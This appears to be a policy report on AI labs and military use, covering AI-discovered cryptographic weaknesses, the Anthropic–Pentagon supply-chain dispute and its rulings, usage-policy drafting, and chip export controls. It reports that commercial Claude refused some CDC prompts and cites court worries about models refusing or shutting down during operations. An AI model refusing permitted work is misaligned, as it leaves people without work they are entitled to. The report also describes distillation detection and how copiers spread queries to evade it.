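Anthropic published two sets of AI-discovered results on cryptography in 2026 and withheld a third. In July it described attacks on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and on a weakened version of the AES cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use, according to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026). On 30 November it published results on lattices, a type of mathematics behind many schemes designed to resist quantum computers. The new attack would need quantum computing resources "of astronomical proportions" to threaten today's systems, according to Goldwasser's *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026).

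The third set concerns cryptography that now protects the internet. In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI wrote that their researchers had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The companies reported the weaknesses to the US government and restricted access to them, and they are not publishing their methods or the exact dates of discovery. They did publicise the remedy, which is to move to the new post-quantum standards. Both now plan to move their systems by the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now. They said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public.

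Shevlane and Dafoe's framework supports this combination of private disclosure and omitted detail. A good defence exists, but banks, hospitals and governments need time to replace their systems, and a published attack could help attackers until they finish. The July attacks did not carry that risk, which explains their different treatment better than a change in attitude towards openness would.

When details are withheld, outsiders can't check the findings. Cryptography Engineering's *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a blog post about the July work, explains that a complete attack like the one on HAWK is easy to verify because the finder can share code for anyone to run. Subtler results, such as the one on AES, take more work. Even with a computer-checked proof, experts may have to confirm that the theorem matches the intended claim. In the December case, the public has neither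 the code nor the theorem. Organisations deciding how fast to replace their systems have to trust the companies and the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes as well as protecting American ones.

The Trump administration also asked the laboratories to pause this encryption research, and it is unclear whether all of them did, according to *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026), an Axios article reposted on the forum LessWrong (interstice, 2026). The companies had not broken encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power, and some intelligence officials feared that China would steal the work. The joint statement doesn't mention a pause. The NSA is now considering tighter restrictions, according to *NSA told AI labs to halt AI-enabled encryption research* (Wheatley, 2026).

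Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography, had published her article the day before the joint statement. She supports coordination with the government and responsible disclosure, but separates caution about disclosing discoveries from slowing down discovery itself. Nobody, she argues, can assume that mathematical results will stay within one country or a few laboratories. The companies cited her in defence of continuing their tests. (Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, which the article discloses.)

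The officials' fear of theft is the best reply to Goldwasser, because a rival can still get an unpublished result from a company's server. A pause would leave less to steal, but it would also give defenders less warning if Chinese researchers were close to the same result, and neither side has published evidence of how close they are. The form of the request is also a problem, because a private request to a company has no published criteria and no end date. Under NSDD-189, an official who wants to restrict a federally funded result has to classify it, which comes with rules and a way to challenge the classification.

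### Does restriction hurt open science more than a rival?

The main objection to withholding research is that a capable rival will get the result anyway, while students, small laboratories and independent critics will not. Much of the record supports this. PLA tenders mostly name Chinese models, which American secrecy would not have kept from the PLA. Delaying the release of GPT-2 didn't stop two graduates from reproducing it. An embargo also does more harm to a university group that relies on the published paper than to a large company that can hire someone who knows the result.

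Restrictions can also spread further than the danger justifies. Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025), in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, argue that the gap between civilian and military AI is unusually small, which gives governments a reason to over-regulate with measures such as publication blackouts and limits on researchers' travel. Officials who don't understand what a method adds may restrict it as a precaution. This is more a prediction than a finding, but the controls on AI chips show that governments are willing to impose restrictions.

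Supporters of restriction can cite congressional investigators' count of Pentagon-funded papers with Chinese defence co-authors. The count is a reason to screen partners, but it has little bearing on whether to publish, because withholding the papers would not have kept the results from the people who helped write them.

The objection is weaker when the rival can't easily reproduce what the laboratory is holding back. The weights of a leading model, for example, cost far more to reproduce than the method in a paper like Su and McMillan's. Even a few months' delay can help if someone uses the time to repair a weakness, as in the cryptography case.

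Openness also has security benefits. Arditi and colleagues could examine 13 models only because companies had released the weights. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Research Security Policies* describes the question for Congress as whether, and in what ways, the risks of openness may outweigh its benefits. Nobody has measured both the risks and the benefits. A good test would compare similar methods, some published immediately and some after a delay, by how soon each appeared in military papers and how much civilian work it led to. Until then, the evidence favours publishing methods by default and being much more careful with leading models' weights, specialised military data and attacks that have no fix yet.

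### Withholding or sharing safety findings

Safety research is a special case because a country may want its rival to have some of it. If Chinese commanders use a model that mistakes a flock of birds for missiles, Americans are in danger too. But more reliable models also help an army attack, so whether to publish depends on the particular method.

The case for sharing is strongest for methods that prevent false alarms or preserve a human's ability to stop a system, because they are of little use in an attack. Work that makes a model better at finding targets deserves the same scrutiny as capability research, even if it is presented as robustness research.

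Some safeguards stop working once their details are public. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026), the three companies share information through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, about attempts to distil their models. Publishing the exact signals they look for would show a distiller what to avoid, but the companies could still publish how often their detection succeeds and how many innocent customers it flags. A laboratory that tests models for dangerous abilities can publish its methods and scores while keeping some questions secret, so that developers can't train a model to pass. It should let independent testers see the secret questions, because otherwise nobody outside the laboratory can tell whether the test makes models look safer than they are.

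## Writing a lab policy on military use that holds

A developer that keeps its model's weights private can still decide who uses the model and for what. It sets rules for customers in a usage policy and enforces them by contract or by technical means. Several large developers once ruled out military work and later allowed some of it.

| Developer | Earlier rule | Later rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Google | From 2018, no weapons and no surveillance that breaks international norms | Since February 2025, general commitments to human oversight and international law |
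| OpenAI | Until January 2024, no "military and warfare" use | A narrower ban on developing weapons or harming people, then "lawful operational use" on Pentagon networks in 2026 |
| Meta | No military use of its Llama models | Since November 2024, an exception for US defence agencies and their contractors, later extended to allies |
| Anthropic | From 2024, exceptions to its general policy for selected government agencies | By early 2026, only two limits that it refused to drop for the Pentagon |
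| DeepSeek | In its 2023 model licence, no military use | Since January 2025, a standard open-source licence with no limits on use |

Google's pledge was weaker than it looked. It covered weapons and other technologies whose "principal purpose" was to injure people. A general-purpose model has no principal purpose, so Google could have argued that giving Gemini to military planners was consistent with the pledge. Google had also made the pledge to the public, so no customer or regulator could stop the company from dropping it.

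The military-use bans on open-weight models had a different weakness, since the developer can't see who is using the files. Meta's ban did not stop the researchers who built ChatBIT. Within days of the first news reports about that model, Meta announced its American exception. Its licence now permits military use by US forces but not by the PLA, although both can download the same weights. Zhipu's early ChatGLM licence also prohibited military use, but the company later moved to unrestricted licences. PLA units can run DeepSeek's R1 today without breaking its licence.

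### The Anthropic and Pentagon dispute

The hardest test of a usage policy so far began in autumn 2025, when Anthropic and the Pentagon were discussing putting Claude on GenAI.mil. Anthropic had already loosened its rules for military customers. By January 2026 they could use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to remove every remaining restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

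Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, explained the company's reasons for the limits in emails to Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief. He wrote that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given the possible cost of a mistake. On surveillance, Anthropic argued that AI can do things existing law was not written to address, and that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended. Amodei said the limits came from knowing how the models fail and were not meant to second-guess military operations. He also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

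The Pentagon mainly argued that elected leaders and their appointees, not a supplier, should decide how the armed forces fight. In January 2026 Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that all the department's AI contracts allow "any lawful use". He met Amodei on 24 February and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the limits.

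Anthropic refused publicly on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. On 3 March Hegseth formally designated Anthropic under two laws. According to Lawfare, only one earlier use of either law had been publicly reported.

Michael had set out the Pentagon's reasons in a four-page memo. He wrote that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a war, and that the company wanted terms stricter than the law. He also cited an incident in which an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor's use of Claude in an operation abroad. According to media reports in the court record, cited in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the contractor was Palantir and the operation was the capture of Venezuela's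 president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. Anthropic suggested that the incident was a misunderstanding, and Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designation that the company did not object to that use.

The two sides kept negotiating after this. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received formal notice, Michael emailed Amodei about the contract wording and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

### Two laws and two rulings

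Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the two laws have separate routes for challenges. The laws look similar, but differences in their wording affected the results.

| | Section 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who can pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage, maliciously add unwanted functions or "otherwise subvert" a system | Sabotage, maliciously add unwanted functions, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
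| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) |
| Ruling | Struck down on 27 August 2026 | Upheld 2–1 on 25 September 2026 |

Judge Rita Lin, in San Francisco, had temporarily blocked the measures in March. In August she ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for criticising it, and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. Lin also found that Anthropic did not meet the definition in Section 3252. Anthropic could not access or change a model after delivery, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. Days before Hegseth called Anthropic a threat, he had threatened to treat it as essential to national security, and the record did not show which milder measures the Pentagon had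 considered. Lin accepted that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

In April, the appeals court had refused to suspend the other designation while it heard the case. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judges managing the Pentagon's AI supply during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the D.C. Circuit's September opinion, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), and Judge Neomi Rao joined it. They read "manipulate" as skilfully controlling something and "deny" as declining to allow it, so a supplier's motive is irrelevant. Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude and could do so with each new version. These restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked.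 The majority accepted that Anthropic meant well but wrote that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

Anthropic can't change a delivered model, but the majority answered that the Pentagon will want newer models and Anthropic decides how to train them. Katsas and Rao also thought that Hegseth could break with Anthropic entirely instead of examining every use of Claude by every major contractor. In their view, any failure to give notice did no harm, because Anthropic later made its case and Hegseth rejected it. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's worry about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing military operations to fail.

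Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that "manipulate" takes its meaning from surrounding words such as "sabotage" and "maliciously", so Congress must have meant subversive acts carried out by deception. Anthropic had been open about its restrictions and written them into contracts. In her view, the law did not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government disliked. She also warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same designation. Henderson would have decided the case on the statute alone, so she did not address the free-speech question, as Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) points out.

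The two courts relied on much the same timeline to judge the Pentagon's motive. The majority noted that the Pentagon had tolerated Anthropic's advocacy for two years and acted only when the contract talks failed. Lin noted that the Pentagon had also tolerated the usage limits for two years and acted only after Amodei criticised it in public. The timing doesn't show which view is right, because Amodei criticised the Pentagon and refused its demand in the same public statement. The better evidence for Lin's view is Michael's memo, which complains of Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The better evidence for the majority's view is that Hegseth demanded the same contract term before and after Amodei's statement.

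Henderson's reading of the statute seems better, though it isn't the law for now. The majority's definition is so broad that it could cover any supplier that trains its model to refuse something and says so. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from CCIA, a trade group that supported Anthropic in court, makes a similar criticism. But the Pentagon's practical concern is real. A commander who relies on a model needs to know when it will refuse, and a supplier's good intentions don't provide that information.

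Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on 13 October. In its petition, Anthropic argues that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not acted on the petition by late November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to grant the rehearing because it has reversed rulings that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, argues that the law's legislative history also favours Anthropic.

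The designation under the 2018 supply chain act remains in force and keeps Claude out of the Pentagon's systems and out of contractors' work for the Pentagon. The Section 3252 designation is void, and Lin's ruling also blocks Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order against all business with Anthropic. Further appeals could change either result.

### Permitted and banned uses

A policy should begin with definitions, which are clearer when they sort uses by what the model does. A developer might allow translation, logistics and medical work without further conditions, require human review for intelligence and cyber operations, and ban a short list of other uses. The term "military use" is too broad, since it covers a hospital's records as well as a missile, and "harmful use" is too vague for customers to know what it covers.

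An advantage of banning only what the law bans is that the customer already has lawyers and procedures for it. But the customer also interprets the law, often in secret, and can sometimes change it. For example, the Pentagon could narrow OpenAI's ban on autonomous weapons by revising its own policy on human control.

Mass surveillance is harder to define than autonomous weapons. An agency might legally buy location records, social media posts and purchase histories, then have a model combine them into profiles of a million people. A workable clause could forbid the customer from building searchable profiles of Americans without a court order or a written reason for suspecting each person. That clause would still allow an agency to run a million separate searches, so it would also need to limit the number of searches.

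### Rewriting "no autonomous weapons"

The phrase "no autonomous weapons" is vague enough that both sides can claim to be right. The D.C. Circuit's opinion more usefully describes a model that identifies an object as a military target, determines that the criteria for attack are met, "and launches a weapon strike". The Pentagon's directive on autonomy similarly covers weapons that can select and engage targets without further human intervention, but it requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", which nobody could measure from a log.

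A clause that the two sides could check might read as follows. The numbers are only illustrative.

> The customer will not use the model to select a target for a weapon, or to release a weapon, unless a person has approved that target. Before release, the person must have seen the evidence for the target and had a working way to reject it. An approval covers one object, or one group that the person has viewed together, and expires after 30 minutes. The customer will record the model version, its output, the approver, the decision and the times, and keep the record for five years. A strike without a matching record breaks this clause. This clause does not cover defence against incoming missiles, shells or drones, or exercises without live weapons.

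Applying it to particular cases shows where it works and where it needs more.

| Situation | Is the clause broken? | What settles it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The model lists likely launchers and an officer approves each strike | No | The approval records |
| A drone loses its radio link and hits the lorry an officer approved ten minutes earlier | No | The approval and impact times |
| The drone can't find that lorry and picks another | Yes | No approval exists for the lorry it hit |
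| A ship's defences fire at an incoming missile without approval | No | The exemption for incoming weapons |
| An officer approves 200 targets in an hour | Unclear | The times average 18 seconds per target, but don't show whether the officer looked at the evidence |
| Engineers use the model to write software for a drone that chooses its own targets | No | The model wrote the software but does not choose the targets |

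The 18-second approvals are the most likely way for a user to comply with the clause while defeating its purpose. The parties could require a second reviewer once one officer has approved more than 20 targets in an hour. They would have to decide separately whether to ban the engineering work, which is closer to weapons development than to weapons use.

This wording addresses one of the Pentagon's main objections, because nobody has to call the developer during an operation. It also fits Anthropic's reasoning about reliability. If Claude's mistakes are the problem, the clause could expire once a model passes a test both sides have agreed on. The surveillance limit couldn't expire this way, because a more accurate model would make mass surveillance more effective without making it less objectionable.

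Hegseth might still have refused this clause, since he objected to a private company setting any limit beyond the law. Better drafting can't resolve that objection, though it can prevent arguments about what a limit means.

### Which governments and owners may buy

A policy should name the governments that may buy, or publish the test for choosing them, and say whether police and intelligence agencies are included. Country alone is a poor test because agencies within one country differ, as Microsoft found in Israel. A better test also includes how the agency has used similar tools and whether any court or parliament supervises it.

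The developer's own government can also overrule its choice of customers. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* that the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend two models in June 2026, and that developers in India lost access overnight.

When a customer is a company, the developer needs to know who owns it. Anthropic has long refused to sell in China, and in September 2025 it extended the ban to companies anywhere that are more than 50 per cent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies based in China or other unsupported regions. A Chinese group's subsidiary in Singapore therefore can't buy Claude, although it would pass a simple address check.

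An ownership threshold needs a rule for chains of companies. Suppose a Chinese company owns 60 per cent of a holding company, which owns 60 per cent of the customer. Multiplying the shares gives the Chinese company a 36 per cent interest, below the threshold, but it controls the holding company and through it the customer. The policy should therefore go by control at each step rather than by the multiplied share. It should also say whether to add together the shares of unrelated Chinese owners, which the suspended American affiliates rule would do.

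The usual way around an ownership rule is to buy access through a reseller whose owners are acceptable, so the contract should require resellers to identify their customers and let the developer check. Buyers can also lie about their owners, and China's limits on foreign access to company registries make this harder to detect. A strict ownership threshold will also exclude ordinary businesses that do no military work, a drawback the developer should acknowledge.

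### Exceptions and who grants them

Some exceptions are reasonable. A developer whose model refuses to discuss explosives should probably let it do so for a bomb-disposal team. The developer should grant each exception in writing before work starts, for a named agency and purpose, with an end date. The sales team should not have the final say, because it earns money when exceptions are approved. A small group with legal, security and technical members could decide, and report the number and type of exceptions to the board.

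Granting exceptions during operations is much riskier. Michael said in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon at a December 2025 meeting to call them in real time if it needed an exception to one of the two limits. His memo described this as an "approval role in the operational decision chain". Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role beyond its usage policy. An officer who has to call a company before acting will see the call as a request for permission, though Anthropic may have thought it was being flexible. The company would also have to judge a secret operation in minutes.

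Exceptions also tend to spread. Meta's exception grew from American agencies to a long list of allies in less than a year. Setting an end date for each exception helps because someone then has to argue for renewal, though a group that renews every exception automatically has in effect changed the policy.

### Contract terms

The contract has to bind everyone who handles the model. Claude reached the Pentagon through partner companies, so a limit that bound only Anthropic's direct customers would have left out the soldiers and contractors using Claude. The contract should require each partner to include the limits in its own contracts. It should also specify which document prevails if two conflict, and require both parties to sign any change.

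In the Venezuela incident, Anthropic's question to a contractor became part of the case for excluding it from the Pentagon's supply chain. Each side should therefore name a person with the right clearance to handle questions about use, and the contract should state that asking a question is not an objection or a threat to withdraw service.

Contract terms mostly fail when the customer has other suppliers, as Anthropic found when the Pentagon moved most of its classified work to rival models. Developers could agree on common minimum terms, though competition law may limit such agreements.

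A European developer that refused military work would also depend on its contract. Constantin notes that the EU's AI Act excludes systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, so the developer would have no regulation to rely on.

### Technical enforcement

Developers can train a model to refuse banned requests, run separate software that checks prompts and answers, or keep the model on their own servers so that they can cut off access. Each method affects how much the military trusts the product. In 2025, the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem, but the government later cited the refusals in court as evidence against the company.

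After the September ruling, an American developer takes a legal risk by enforcing a limit through technical means, because Katsas and Rao relied partly on the restrictions that Anthropic trains into Claude. A developer that wrote its limits only into a contract would give the Pentagon less reason to fear a sudden refusal, but would depend entirely on the Pentagon to keep its word.

Disclosure would reduce the conflict. The developer could give the customer a list of the requests each version will refuse, let the customer test that version before delivery, and promise not to replace it without consent. The Pentagon and its cloud providers already test each Claude model. At the May hearing, Katsas objected that even a tested model might not work as the government wants, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. That is true of every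 large model, so it is a reason to keep a backup supplier as well as to test.

Technical limits fail completely once the customer has the weights and is free to train them further, and they may not survive distillation.

### Preventing unauthorised distillation

A developer's terms usually prohibit using a model's outputs to train a competing model, but a distant laboratory may ignore them. The developer therefore needs to make large-scale copying slow, expensive and easy to notice. It can verify customers' identities, limit how many answers a new account can request, and look for groups of accounts that share payment details or send systematic questions about one skill. It can also show a summary of the model's reasoning instead of the full text, which makes the reasoning harder to copy.

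These measures work better against bulk copying than against small military projects. The PLA's code-summary model needed answers on only one narrow task. A project like that could stay below any sensible limit or use data that someone else has published. Copiers can also spread their questions over many resellers and accounts.

Legitimate research can also trigger false alarms. A university testing a model for bias may send thousands of similar questions, which looks much like distillation. A reviewer should therefore contact a verified customer before closing its account.

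### Monitoring on classified networks

On a classified network, a developer usually can't check for banned uses. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California, Claude Gov records a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic can't see the scores, and the software that records them can't interrupt the model. Even with a clear definition of a banned use, Anthropic might never have learned of a violation.

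The customer would have to keep the logs, and someone independent of the unit using the model would have to read them. The obvious candidate in the United States is an inspector general, an official who audits a department from within. Every three months, the inspector general could compare a random sample of strikes with the approval records and tell the developer only how many strikes had no record of approval, without revealing targets or methods.

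The developer could instead place its own cleared engineers with the customer, as OpenAI agreed to do. They would understand the model better than an auditor would, but they might not be allowed to tell their employer what they saw. They would also have spent months helping the unit succeed, which would make them poor judges of whether it broke the rules.

An inspector general still works for the government, and the President can dismiss one. A unit that wanted to hide a use of the model could also switch to another model or leave the use out of the log. An audit is therefore more likely to find carelessness than deliberate evasion.

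### What happens after a breach

The policy should set out how the developer will respond to a breach before anyone knows which customer will commit one. For an unclear or minor breach, the customer could have 30 days to explain and correct it. For a serious one, the developer could suspend that use, as Microsoft did with one Israeli unit, and end the contract if the breach continued. Senior managers should have to record their reasons if they decide not to act.

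Suspending a model during military operations is difficult because it could endanger soldiers and civilians who had nothing to do with the breach. It may also be unlawful, because a presidential memo in June 2026 required suppliers to get the government's approval before disabling, degrading or modifying a model that American forces depend on. An American developer should therefore not promise its staff or the public that it will switch the model off.

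A lab can instead refuse to supply the next version, decline to renew the contract and help the customer move elsewhere. The effect grows over time, because a military that wants current models can't keep an old one for long. The majority gave the same reason why the Pentagon couldn't keep the version of Claude it had already tested.

The developer also has to be able to survive the business it may lose by keeping its rule. Anthropic said the designation cost it billions of dollars in lost business, and more than 100 corporate customers contacted it with doubts about working with it. A smaller company with one large military customer might not survive a comparable loss, so its board should decide which limits it would keep despite that risk. If it would keep none, accepting lawful use from the start is more honest than publishing a ban it will drop under pressure.

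### Employees' influence

Employees have sometimes changed a company's policy when customers and regulators had no reason to. Google's staff helped end its work on Project Maven in 2018, and the company wrote its weapons pledge soon afterwards. Employees have struggled to keep that influence. In April 2024 Google dismissed about 50 people after protests over its cloud contract with Israel's government, and it removed the weapons pledge the following year.

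Employees of OpenAI and Google, two of Anthropic's main competitors, filed a brief supporting the company in the appeals court. In the San Francisco case, 38 people working in AI warned in a brief that the government's measures would discourage open professional debate. Lin cited that brief in support of her finding that the measures would chill speech. The OpenAI and Google employees did not persuade the appeals court's majority, and both companies signed agreements for lawful use on classified networks.

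A policy can give employees influence that doesn't depend on public protest. The company could announce any loosening of the rules 60 days before it takes effect, let people decline military projects without harming their careers, and give them a way to report suspected breaches to the board. On classified work, only cleared employees would know enough to object, and they may have to report through the government instead. Before these employees join a project, the company should establish which official can lawfully receive their complaints.

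## Checking whether a control has worked

A control has worked if it leaves a military with less than it would otherwise have had, and the difference is large enough to justify the burden on everyone else. Governments and companies more often report the number of licences refused, university partnerships ended, or accounts closed by a developer. These counts, including the Pentagon's tally of ended university partnerships, measure activity but don't show whether a military lost anything it needed.

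To estimate a control's effect, an evaluator has to compare what the military has now with what it would have had without the control. What it has now includes any substitutes, such as smuggled chips, slower Chinese chips or an open-weight model. Nobody can observe what it would have had, so researchers usually look for similar firms, universities or products that the control didn't cover. The evaluator also has to count the harm to others, including exporters who lost sales and researchers who lost collaborators.

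### Delay and denial

Many controls only delay a military, and anyone who checks early can mistake the delay for denial. Suppose a military laboratory would have had 1,000 Nvidia H100 chips running from January. A control blocks the purchase, so the laboratory gets 400 smuggled H100s running in July and 600 Huawei chips in October, each about 0.76 times as fast as an H100. (The quantities and dates are invented.) In the first year it has 3,768 H100-months of computing instead of 12,000, a loss of 69 per cent. In the second year the loss is only 14 per cent. Whether the delay was worthwhile depends on what the military's rivals did with the time.

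The best example of denial so far is in chipmaking equipment. Since 2019 the Dutch government, at American urging, has kept China from getting extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the smallest features on a chip. *Buy What It Can, Steal What It Must* (House Select Committee on the CCP, 2026) credits this policy with leaving China unable to make 5-nanometre chips at scale. That is plausible because only one company in the world makes the machines.

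The House Select Committee on China is a party to the policy dispute. Its April 2026 report urges Congress to pass six bills that would tighten controls or their enforcement. The court cases it cites are easy to check. The report also asserts that without Western supplies and stolen model capabilities China "could not field a competitive AI industry", but it offers no comparison to support this counterfactual claim.

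### How much computing power China has

Since 2022, 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, a newsletter from the research group Epoch AI. Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, will produce roughly a twenty-fifth as much total computing power as Nvidia, according to Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*

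Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, used satellite photographs to examine one of China's largest AI data centres. They used the size and number of the cooling units to estimate how much power the computers inside could draw, and from that how many Huawei chips were running. They estimated that the site's computing capacity was equivalent to 81,000 H100s, about 7 per cent of that of the largest American site. The 90 per cent range is wide, from 36,000 to 141,000.

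American controls probably explain much of this shortage, but not all of it, because Beijing has also held up imports of H200s that Washington had licensed. There is clearly demand for these chips, since the House Select Committee on the CCP cites reports that more than 400,000 could go to three Chinese internet companies alone.

Counting chips inside China also misses what Chinese companies use abroad. ByteDance was reportedly using Aolani Cloud to deploy about 36,000 Nvidia B200 chips in Malaysia. At Cottier and Bye's rate of about 2.5 H100s per B200, those chips equal about 90,000 H100s, more than the whole Horinger site. Alibaba reportedly trained its latest Qwen models in South-East Asia, and the PLA has named Qwen in tenders. A chip that never entered China may therefore have contributed to a model that the PLA wants.

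An October forecast from the South China Morning Post, reported by the Russian trade site ServerNews (2026), put China's remote access to foreign computing at the equivalent of 1 million H100s this year and 2.8 million by the end of 2027. The new American rule on remote access took effect weeks later, so the forecast is a rough baseline for judging the rule. It is too early to tell whether the rule has worked, although the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) claimed success in its title the day the rule came out.

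Huawei's own chips are an awkward case because another evasion helped to produce them. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC made nearly three million computing dies (the pieces of silicon that do the calculations) for Sophgo, a Chinese design company that diverted them to Huawei. Cottier and Bye report estimated sales of 907,000 of Huawei's 910C chips and 600,000 of its 910Bs by March 2026. Each 910C contains two dies and each 910B contains one, so those sales needed about 2.4 million dies, fewer than TSMC had supplied. Chinese factories made some of Huawei's dies, so TSMC's share must be smaller than these figures suggest, but Huawei's sales so far are still poor evidence that China can replace foreign manufacturing.

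### Smuggling and military tenders

The committee's report lists these American criminal cases.

| Date | What prosecutors alleged | Amount |
| --- | --- | --- |
| August 2025 | Two people made at least 21 shipments through Singapore and Malaysia | Tens of millions of dollars |
| November 2025 | Four people used a Florida property company to send chips through Malaysia and Thailand | $3.89 million in payments from China |
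| December 2025 | Three people exported, or tried to export, H100s and H200s relabelled with an invented brand name | At least $160 million |
| March 2026 | A co-founder of the server maker Super Micro and two associates diverted servers, using dummies to fool auditors | $2.5 billion |
| March 2026 | Three people tried to order 750 servers through Thai front companies | $170 million |

One defendant in the December case pleaded guilty. The rest of the table lists charges, some for attempts, so adding up the amounts would overstate what is known to have reached China. The Super Micro case makes up well over four-fifths of the total, so the known trade would look much smaller if investigators had missed it. This is a good reason not to estimate undetected smuggling from detected cases. If each chip and its share of a server cost $40,000, $2.5 billion would buy about 62,500 chips.

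The committee interprets the growing number of smuggling cases as a failure of deterrence, but better enforcement could also produce more cases. Smuggling is also evidence that a control is having some effect, because nobody would pay to relabel chips as "adapters" if they could buy them openly. The useful comparison is between the quantity smuggled and the quantity buyers would have bought legally without the control, and neither number is known.

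The committee does not identify a military buyer in any of the chip cases it describes. Its best military example concerns software. Cadence Design Systems agreed to plead guilty and pay more than $140 million over exports of chip-design tools, through front organisations, to the PLA's National University of Defence Technology. The committee nonetheless writes that military-civil fusion "systematically" absorbs what Chinese companies obtain by fraud. The public record of papers and tenders supports occasional transfers, not a system that captures everything.

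PLA tenders show another limit of chip controls. The May 2025 request for 16 H100s came more than two years after Washington restricted their sale to China, so the unit apparently still expected someone to supply them. Sixteen chips would fit in a couple of servers, and two H100s can hold a 70-billion-parameter model stored at 16 bits per parameter, which takes up about 140 gigabytes. Export controls are unlikely to stop a determined army from getting so few chips. They can do more to limit the companies that train the models, which affects the PLA later and less directly.

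### Comparing listed firms with similar unlisted ones

It is harder to measure the effect of putting an organisation on the Entity List, because the government picks organisations that are already unusual. A fast-growing company with military customers may be more likely both to be listed and to file patents. The better studies therefore subtract one change from another:

effect = (change among listed firms) − (change among similar unlisted firms)

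This method, called difference-in-differences, removes fixed differences between the groups but not the effect of something else that happened to only one group, such as a new subsidy for listed firms.

*Technological Decoupling?*, a World Bank paper by Cao, de Nicola and colleagues (2024), compared 182 firms on the Entity List with unlisted firms that had similar characteristics and patent records. Listing reduced the number and quality of firms' patents, with quality measured partly by how often later patents cited them. The decline came entirely from firms that had previously worked with American inventors, and firms with many earlier patents were affected less. Losing collaborators therefore seems to have mattered more than losing access to parts.

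Two other studies, both of companies publicly traded in China, found the opposite. *The Impact of U.S. Entity List on Enterprise Innovation in China*, which covers 2017 to 2022, reports that listing significantly increased patent applications and research spending. *U.S.–China trade conflicts and R&D investment* found that the research intensity of listed manufacturers rose by 16.58 per cent the next year. If intensity means research spending relative to sales, as it usually does, falling sales could explain some of the rise.

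These results may conflict less than they seem to. Publicly traded companies tend to be large, and Cao and colleagues found that firms with more patents were hurt less. A firm can also spend more on research and get less from it, particularly if it is rebuilding something it used to import. Cao and colleagues adjusted for quality, which makes their measure better than a simple count of applications, but their patent data end in 2021, before the main controls on AI chips.

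The most detailed effect sizes come from an older control on products. In 2007 the United States began requiring licences for certain dual-use goods if the exporter knew they were for military use in China. Officials had considered 77 product categories and dropped 18 after a review. *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares Chinese firms that had imported goods in the 59 controlled categories with firms that had imported goods only in the dropped ones.

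| Outcome, compared with the period before the rule | Change |
| --- | --- |
| Value of controlled goods imported from the United States | −89.5% |
| Value of controlled goods imported from all countries | −55.4% |
| Research and development spending | +49.1% |
| Patent applications | +41.3% |
| Related patent applications by Chinese suppliers of the controlled goods | +361% |

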